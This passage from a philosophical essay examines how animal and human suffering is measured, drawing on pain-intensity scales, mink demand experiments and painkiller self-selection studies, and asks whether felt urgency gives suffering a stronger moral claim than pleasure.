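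Researchers then estimate how long an animal spends at each level. Many slaughterhouses stun chickens by passing an electric current through a bath of water, and Welfare Footprint compares an effective setting with one chosen to limit damage to the carcass. The table gives its estimates in seconds per bird. The last column uses invented weights that count one second of Disabling pain as ten seconds of Hurtful pain, and one second of Excruciating pain as a hundred seconds of Hurtful pain.

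| Setting | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stunning | 62 | 70 | 1 | 133 | 862 |
| Low carcass damage | 68 | 156 | 70 | 294 | 8,628 |

The second setting is about twice as bad if every second counts equally, and about ten times as bad if the seconds are weighted. The times are averages over a flock, so one second of Excruciating pain per bird could mean that one bird in a hundred endures it for 100 seconds. The second setting is worse at every level of pain, so the comparison is useful even without weights.

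The pinching shoe, which its wearer noticed for 20 minutes out of eight hours, shows a problem with measuring Annoying pain. The scale defines this as pain that sufferers can ignore most of the time, so all 480 minutes would presumably count if the discomfort stayed at the edge of awareness. How much those minutes matter then depends on the weight given to Annoying pain.

The scale defines intensity as unpleasantness but measures it mostly by disruption, so it relies on the tracking assumption that worse feelings disrupt more. That assumption fails in some of the cases discussed earlier. A mosquito bite that someone can't leave alone would count as Hurtful because it holds their attention, although it is only slightly unpleasant. For apathetic gloom, the criteria conflict. The sufferer has given up most activities, which suggests Disabling pain, but she would make little effort to get relief,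 which suggests Annoying pain. A researcher has to choose which criterion to follow because the definitions don't rank them.

Risk-taking can mislead too. Welfare Footprint treats running into danger as one sign of Excruciating pain, when the animal does so because of the pain or to escape it. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod also exposed themselves to harm, but they did so because a laser made the rod attractive. A dog that hurls itself at the door when its owner comes home ignores everything else, but it may be delighted. The scale applies only to negative states, so a researcher must already know that the dog feels bad before using the scale to measure how bad.

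Relying on attention causes another difficulty when an animal has two pains at once. Welfare Footprint's *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare* explains that its estimates have so far added the pains' durations, so two pains that last for the same five hours count as ten hours. But if a Disabling pain takes up nearly all of a hen's attention, two of them can't both do so at the same time. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Welfare Footprint asks researchers to state whether they have adjusted an estimate for attention. The adjustment makes sense if attention is part of what makes pain bad. If attention is only a sign of how bad a pain is, a second pain might make the hen feel worse even though she had no attention left to give it.

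### The price an animal will pay

Researchers can test what an animal wants instead of rating its distress. In *From an animal's point of view* (1990), the zoologist Marian Dawkins argued that how much an animal will do or give up to get something shows how much it matters to the animal. A hen might walk to a dust bath just because it is nearby. If she still goes when she has to push a heavy door, the bath probably matters to her. If she goes almost as often however heavy the door is, she is treating the bath the way she treats food. Dawkins thought that animals are likely to suffer when we keep them from things they want this much.

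Economists measure this with elasticity, which here is the slope of a graph of log visits against log door weight. Suppose doubling the weight of the door to a dust bath cuts a hen's visits from 20 a day to 18. The elasticity is log(18/20)/log 2, or about −0.15. If the same change cuts her visits to a perch from 20 to 5, the elasticity is −2. The closer the elasticity is to zero, the more her demand resembles demand for a necessity.

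Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this approach to find out whether mink miss anything on fur farms. Their draft, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gives the details. Each of 16 mink lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One compartment was empty. The others held a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a box of hay to nest in, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, or new objects such as traffic cones. The researchers weighted the doors with up to 1.25 kilograms and kept each weight on for a week.

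The mink worked hardest for the pool. The pool ranked first on elasticity and on three other measures, including the heaviest weight the animals would push and their total effort. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, they pushed 17% more weight in total to swim than to reach the hay, their second choice.

The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours, or took away their food, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34% on average without the pool and by 50% without food, but not when the mink lost the hay or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues conclude that caging mink on fur farms frustrates them, particularly by preventing them from swimming.

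This is good evidence that swimming mattered to the mink, especially since a mink that only wanted to get out of its cage could have gone to the empty compartment. The draft reports no significant difference between the cortisol responses to losing the pool and losing food, but the statistic it gives (t = 2.47 with 13 degrees of freedom) would normally count as significant, so one of the two is presumably a slip. Cortisol also rose most in the mink that became most active when they lost the pool (a correlation of 0.70). Because cortisol helps to supply energy for activity, some of the rise may reflect how much the mink moved rather than how bad they felt.

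The mink pushed nearly as much weight for the hay as for the pool, but losing the hay had no measurable effect on their cortisol. They may not have missed it much because their home cage had its own nest box. Pushing a heavy weight for something shows that an animal wants it, but how much the animal minds losing it depends partly on what else it has. These mink had also been using the pool for weeks. A mink that has never seen a pool can't miss it in the same way, though it might still have a restless urge to do something its cage doesn't allow.

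Measures of how hard an animal will work for a resource also have technical limits. *Using economic techniques*, an abstract on a four-year study of mink, reports that the four measures agreed well and predicted the animals' hormone responses, but that elasticity depended on how much effort a resource required at the outset. Suppose reaching the pool already takes as much effort as pushing one unit of weight. Raising the weight from one unit to two then raises the total effort only from two units to three. If visits fall by 20%, a researcher who counts only the weight calculates an elasticity of log 0.8/log 2, about −0.32, when the true figure is log 0.8/log 1.5, about −0.55. Leaving out the effort of reaching the pool makes the pool look more like a necessity than it is.

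The larger problem is inferring how an animal feels from how hard it will work. Mason and colleagues justify this inference by the key role that pleasure plays in motivating choice. Pleasure often does play that role, but rats with extra dopamine will work harder for a reward without enjoying it more. A mink could in principle push open a heavy door to reach a pool because it finds the pool delightful, because the pool only relieves its restlessness, or because it feels compelled to.

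### Animals that choose painkillers

*Assessing pain in animals* (2002) quotes a definition of animal pain as an aversive experience that triggers protective reactions and makes the animal learn to avoid its cause. On this definition, those reactions can't be independent evidence of pain. Testing whether an injured animal will seek out a pain-relieving drug is more informative, because a reflex to protect a leg wouldn't lead the animal to the drug.

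In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (2000), Danbury and colleagues offered lame and healthy chickens two feeds, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and it made up a larger share of the diet in birds that were more severely lame. If the birds had just liked the taste, the healthy ones should have eaten as much of it. The simplest explanation is that the lame birds felt better after eating it and learned to choose it.

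In *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain* (2009), King and colleagues gave rats pain-relieving drugs in one chamber and later let them choose where to go. Rats with a damaged nerve preferred that chamber, but uninjured rats did not. The comparison is useful because some painkillers, such as morphine, can be rewarding in themselves. If a drug attracts only injured rats, it is probably because the drug takes away something bad.

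The table shows the results we would expect on three measures if an animal were escaping a bad state, drawn to a good one, or acting compulsively.

| Measure | Escaping something bad | Drawn to something good | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a high price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stress response on losing access | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Chooses a painkiller only when injured | Yes | No | No, unless the injury started it |

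Only the painkiller test separates the first explanation from the others, and it works only for states that a drug can relieve. No drug removes a mink's wish to swim and nothing else. The test also shows that the animal values relief, but not how much. Researchers could measure how hard the lame birds will work for the drugged feed, but then they would again have to interpret the amount of work.

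### Four things that welfare might be

St. Jules's classification of welfare helps explain why these measures mislead. He distinguishes four types of welfare that depend on an individual's own point of view. The first is pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The second is felt desires, whose strength he would judge by their pull on attention. The third is judgements of value, such as a patient's belief that a risky operation would be better than years of pain. The fourth is the choices we make or would make.

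The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Case | Unpleasantness | Felt desire for change | Judgement that the state is bad | Effort to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby with a burn | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Paralysed patient with toothache | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apathetic gloom | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Mosquito bite | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

A researcher who measured feelings by effort would conclude that the bite was the worst of these states and that the patient was fine. One who relied on judgements would leave out the baby. St. Jules worries that measuring one type through another may lead to both mistakes, giving the first type the wrong weight and leaving out individuals who have it but lack the second. Animals, for example, may have feelings without beliefs about value.

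Most of the methods in this section mix the types. Kahneman defines a moment's value by a disposition to act and then asks people about their feelings. Welfare Footprint defines pain as a feeling and judges its intensity mainly by attention and behaviour. Mason and colleagues observed the choices mink made and drew a conclusion about frustration. Mixing the types is defensible because unpleasant feelings usually give rise to desires, and desires usually lead to choices. But researchers need to find out how closely feelings, desires and choices match for each kind of state.

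St. Jules thinks that feelings, felt desires and judgements may each matter in their own right, but he doubts that choices do, since things don't matter any less to a person who can't move. He also thinks that little or nothing would matter to a being like Heathwood's imaginary chess player. Someone who agrees with him might say that a mink's desire to swim counts for something even if the lack of a pool doesn't feel bad. That would be a reason to provide pools, but a different one from preventing unpleasant feelings, and we would need a way to compare the two.

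He doubts that judgements can be compared between individuals. In an example he takes from another author, a political activist who loathes a corrupt politician would rather be herself in jail than be him at a luxury resort. Her preference reflects her values and is very weak evidence of how comfortable jail is. Attention may be easier to compare, but two animals could each give a threat their full attention without being equally frightened.

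### Checking what an urge means

No single test shows whether an animal or person with a strong urge is in a bad state, but some observations give us more reason to think so.

Researchers could test the direction of an urge by offering a caged animal several exits that lead to different places. If it takes whichever exit is easiest, it probably wants to leave the cage. If it waits at one door, something behind that door attracts it. The mink worked harder to reach the pool than an empty space, so they weren't just trying to get away from the cage. But this only shows that the cage isn't what drives the animal. A thirsty animal also waits at the door that leads to water, and its thirst may be very unpleasant. We can ask people whether ending their present state would be enough, whatever came next.

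Observing how an animal responds to relief helps with cases like thirst. If a limping dog starts to play an hour after a painkiller, pain was probably holding it back. A drug that also makes animals drowsy or excited could change their behaviour without relieving anything, so researchers also need to give it to healthy animals for comparison. Relief can also reveal a bad state that involved no visible urge. A quiet animal that becomes lively after treatment may have felt worse than it seemed.

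What happens after an individual gets what it wanted also matters. A mink that swims for a while and then settles down to sleep has presumably satisfied its desire. One that dashes to the pool, hardly enters the water and runs straight back to the door looks more compulsive. But animals also return repeatedly to things they enjoy, so we can learn little from the number of visits unless we know what they do when they arrive. We can ask people whether getting what they wanted was as good as they expected.

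The most useful check is a sign of feeling that doesn't depend on the urge. A rat's facial reaction to a taste is one such sign. Cortisol is a poorer one if it rises because a frustrated animal runs about. In the earlier example with 100 moments, 26 contained an urge to get away from the present state, and 22 of those (85%) were bad. Suppose a second sign appears in 70% of bad moments and 10% of the others, whether or not there is an urge. Among the 26 moments with an urge, it would appear on average in 15.4 of the bad ones and 0.4 of the others, so a moment with both signs would be bad about 97% of the time. If the second sign instead followed the urge, it would appear in all 26, and the figure would stay at 85%.

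Researchers also need to look for such signs in animals that show no urge, since a hen that sits still in a corner may feel worse than one that flaps at the door.

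## Whether felt urgency gives a stronger moral claim

A farmer who knew exactly how bad the quiet hen and the flapping hen felt would still have to decide which to treat first and how much effort to spend on each. People can confuse how bad a state feels with how strong a claim to help it gives, because they use "urgent" in two senses. A craving is urgent for the smoker who feels it, while a famine is urgent in the sense that others should deal with it before most other things. Moral urgency, the strength of someone's claim to help, can be great when felt urgency is absent. A hiker who has fallen unconscious in the snow feels no urge, but anyone who finds him ought to help.

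### The monument and the meal

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) asks how we should compare what different people stand to gain or lose. He calls a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. A subjective standard implies that the man's claim to help with the monument is at least as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat, which Scanlon denies.

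The man may want the monument calmly, so the example is about preference, not felt urgency. But if someone's settled willingness to go hungry doesn't determine how strong his claim is, an urge is even less likely to. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, notes that needing a toothbrush, a friend or rent money has a weight in moral thinking that needing a match to light a cigarette lacks. Yet the smoker may feel the need for a match far more keenly than anyone feels the need for a toothbrush.

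The philosopher Thomas Nagel drew a similar contrast in 1986. If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he may have a stronger reason to climb than to stop the headache, but other people have little reason to care whether he reaches the top.

Scanlon's later lecture, *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), suggests why. He argues that a desire hardly ever gives a person a reason to act. The reasons come from whatever makes the thing seem worth having. The builder's reason is that the monument would honour his god. A neighbour who doesn't believe in that god may not share this reason, but she can easily see what is bad about hunger. Scanlon also thinks that the measures of well-being we use in moral argument depend on ideas about what people owe one another. For example, John Rawls's measure of fair shares counts things like income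 and liberties, so two people can have equal shares even if one has a much happier life.

Someone might find this paternalistic. If the monument matters more to the man than anything else, why should it matter less to people who care about him? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes James Griffin's example of scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment that would improve their health. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say we must give them the equipment, which they value less.

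He seems to be right, but his scholars aren't competing with anyone else. Their preferences can determine what form the help should take, but not how much they should get. Similarly, the builder might reasonably sell a food parcel to buy bricks, but he couldn't reasonably demand ten parcels on the grounds that bricks matter more to him than food matters to his hungry neighbours.

Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If food counts for more because it is more urgent, and "more urgent" just means that others should provide it first, we haven't explained why food counts for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related suspicion, that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy, as with central heating. This is less of a problem for severe pain, because we can point to how it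 feels. So the monument example shows that the strength of a preference doesn't fix the strength of a claim, but it leaves open what does.

### The argument that suffering calls for help

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, but that there is no similar call to make a man happier when his life is already going well. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, develops this into what he calls an asymmetry in urgency. In his view, suffering is a problem in itself and is urgent to change, whereas a neutral state that could have been blissful isn't a problem, so making it blissful isn't urgent.

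A participant in the online discussion of deliberately induced pain argued that excruciating pain makes us desperate to end it, and that this desperation seems to be part of the pain's intensity. If we give weight to people's welfare as they experience it, the urgency they feel becomes moral urgency. An equally intense pleasure needn't make anyone desperate to continue it, and if it did, the desperation would probably make the pleasure worse.

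The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Someone in intense suffering feels a desperate need for it to end.
2. Her state is therefore very bad for her.
3. Relieving it therefore takes priority over making contented people happier.
4. A contented person feels no need for more pleasure, so more pleasure would add nothing of value.

A person can accept that suffering has priority and still think that extra pleasure has value. Vinding's asymmetry is compatible with both this view and the view that extra pleasure has no moral importance.

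When someone is desperate for agony to stop, we can safely infer that the agony is bad, because it is also very unpleasant and nearly everyone who has been through it says it was bad. The inference is much less safe as a general rule. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus felt a compulsive urge to keep stimulating herself. If a more urgent feeling always gave a stronger moral claim, her doctors would have had a strong reason to help her do it more often.

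The participant could answer that she had a claim to be free of the compulsion, not to get more stimulation. That is sensible, but it means we must know what an urge drives someone to do, and what it is like to have it, before we can say what help they should get. Most people with a burn would much rather lose the pain than the urge to escape it, so their claim to help seems to come mostly from how the burn feels. Their desperation is good evidence of how it feels.

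### Whether the sufferer has a veto

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, considers letting felt urgency decide whether something the sufferer will value later can make up for her suffering. It can if she would agree, at that very moment, to go on suffering for its sake. If she would give up anything to make the suffering stop, nothing can make up for it. On this view, suffering becomes too bad to outweigh at the point where she would press a "Stop" button.

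The view respects the sufferer's judgement, but it gives strange results for small pains. A toddler having an injection would press "Stop" at once, and no promise of future health would change his mind. His refusal doesn't show that the benefits can't outweigh a second of pain. Tomasik sees a similar difficulty with an unrewarded pinprick, since the person has no selfish reason to consent to it.

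Tomasik also reports an objection from his readers that the same argument can be made for pleasure. Suppose someone thinks a brief, extreme pleasure isn't worth the long suffering that would follow. Once she feels the pleasure, she changes her mind and would accept any amount of suffering to make it continue. If a sufferer's desperation for the pain to stop is enough to rule out a trade, her desperation for the pleasure to continue should be enough to justify one. Tomasik replies only that siding with the sufferer fits his moral intuitions better. Most people would probably side with the sufferer too, but urgency itself can't be the reason, since both people feel it.

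The philosopher Toby Ord objects that people who give suffering special priority are substituting their own tastes for those of the people affected. He thinks we should measure how bad a pain is on the sufferer's own scale. Tomasik answers that the sufferer has more than one scale, because she may accept agony in exchange for later happiness when she is calm and reject the same trade during the agony, and that no impartial position exists from which to choose between the two. This is too pessimistic. As with pain in labour, her judgment of how bad the agony is can be trusted more while she is in it, and when she is calm we can better trust her judgment of what later happiness would be worth.

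### How much priority badness gives

Vinding borrows a case from the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld that compares relief with pleasure. Surgeons give patients anaesthetics to spare them agony. Suppose a drug with no drawbacks could give people a joy as intense as that agony. Mayerfeld thinks providing this drug would be less important than providing anaesthetics.

This is hard to deny, but "less important" could mean several things. Suppose an anaesthetic spares one patient 100 units of suffering and each dose of a drug produces 100 units of joy. If relief counts three times as much as joy, four doses outweigh the anaesthetic, by 400 to 300. If relief always comes first, no number of doses outweighs the anaesthetic. If joy has no value, there is no reason to hand out the drug even when every patient has been treated. Mayerfeld's comparison is consistent with all three views. It also depends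 on our being able to tell when a joy is as intense as an agony, which Vinding notes isn't obvious.

Popper went further and said that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, especially not one man's pain by another's pleasure. This is plausible for torture but very implausible for a slight headache. Under Popper's rule, a band should not play a surprise street concert if it would give one neighbour a slight headache, even if it would delight 500 people who were already having a pleasant evening. Because those listeners were not bored or frustrated, a defender of the rule could not justify the concert as relieving their suffering.

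A more modest case for priority is that someone in agony is much worse off than someone who is content, and many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Tomasik adds that suffering is often easier to prevent, because people who are already doing well tend to get used to improvements. Neither reason depends on felt urgency. This is an advantage, because both also apply to a man in apathetic gloom, who would rank below someone with a mosquito bite if we ranked people by how desperately they wanted their state to change.

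Tomasik's main thought experiment supports giving suffering a stronger priority. Pressing a button would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss as alike in strength as such things can be. It seems obvious to him that you shouldn't press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he hasn't surveyed them. But he also suspects that more people would press the button if it created a single person who alternated between one hour of torture and two hours of bliss. The torture would feel just as urgent, so if he is right, some of the reluctance to press the original button comes from the unfairness of making one person suffer for the happiness of others.

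### Whether the pleasures we know are a fair sample

Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 essay, *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?*, that suffering may seem to deserve so much priority only because evolution has given us terrible pains and fairly modest pleasures. The worst single event for an animal's reproduction, death or a deadly injury, eliminates all the offspring it might have had, while the best gives it roughly one chance at a pregnancy. We would therefore expect evolution to make the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. But Shulman sees no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures, which could make up even for great pains.

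This would also explain much about felt urgency. An animal that didn't struggle frantically to escape a fire would die, while one that stopped eating a ripe fig a minute early would lose very little. No pleasure we know feels as urgent as agony, but this may reflect the risks our ancestors faced rather than the value of pleasure in general.

Shulman himself compares efficiency. He uses H for the most pleasure that any arrangement of matter could produce per joule of energy and D for the most pain, and says that by symmetry he would expect the two to be equal. This doesn't imply that the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain. Suppose a faint pleasure of 1 unit a second uses 0.1 joules a second, and an intense one of 50 units a second uses 10 joules a second. The faint pleasure yields 10 units per joule and the intense one only 5. H could therefore equal D even if pleasure were most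 efficient when faint.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* asks what justifies assuming symmetry. That is a fair question, particularly if Adam Shriver is right that pleasure and pain are two different kinds of experience and not opposite ends of one scale. As another commenter in the online discussion said, equal efficiency is a reasonable guess for someone with no evidence, but we have some. Shulman's argument gives us much more reason to distrust our intuitions about extreme cases than to believe in symmetry.

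The Center for Reducing Suffering also points out that we can compare milder pains with stronger pleasures that people have actually felt. It quotes Anthony DiGiovanni as saying that suffering still seems to him to have priority even when the positive experience is clearly more intense. This is the right sort of test, because evolution's neglect of extreme pleasure can't explain why someone would favour relieving a mild pain over providing a stronger pleasure. But the results so far come from the introspection of a few people, some of whom already held the view, and plenty of others would happily put up with blisters for a day in the mountains.

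The same reply argues that our experience of suffering is limited too, since most of us haven't felt the worst of it. It adds that we may be biased towards symmetry, because our strong attachment to life makes us want to believe that the good in it outweighs the bad. Both points are reasonable, and they leave us unsure how large the priority should be. But Shulman's argument doesn't cast doubt on the claim that a person in agony now is in a terrible state and needs help.

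### Goods that nobody feels driven to

The claim that extra pleasure has no value is the weakest part of the argument from urgency. The Center for Reducing Suffering says that failing to create happiness nobody needs is like a victimless crime. Christoph Fehige, whom Vinding quotes, similarly holds that we do no good by creating an extra preference and then satisfying it. Parfit imagines a man whom somebody else has addicted to a drug and who satisfies the desire every morning. This case supports Fehige's view, but the addict gets no pleasure from his injections. If he woke each morning with a new desire for music and then loved listening to it, it would be much harder to say that he had gained nothing.

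Tomasik compares creating happy people with creating agents who care only about paperclips. The happy people would be glad that we had created them, and the agents would be glad of a universe full of paperclips, but nobody thinks it urgent to provide one. He sees no morally relevant difference between the two desires apart from our prejudices. One difference is that happy people enjoy their lives, while an agent could pursue paperclips without finding anything appealing, as Heathwood's imaginary chess player pursues a win. If the agents did enjoy their paperclips, their enjoyment would seem to be worth something too.

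Tomasik comes close to granting this. He sometimes feels that it would be great to create new minds with wonderful experiences if nothing could go wrong, but he doesn't find it morally urgent. This seems right for people who may never exist. If we don't create them, nobody has a complaint against us, so they have no claim on us, but their happiness could still have value.

People who already exist can have a claim to help even when they feel no need for it. A six-year-old who would rather be outside may feel no urge to learn to read. One reason to teach her is to spare her frustration later, and Fehige can accept that reason. But her teachers also hope that she will come to love books. That hope seems to give them a reason to teach her, even though she is happy now and might never notice what she had missed if she never learned.
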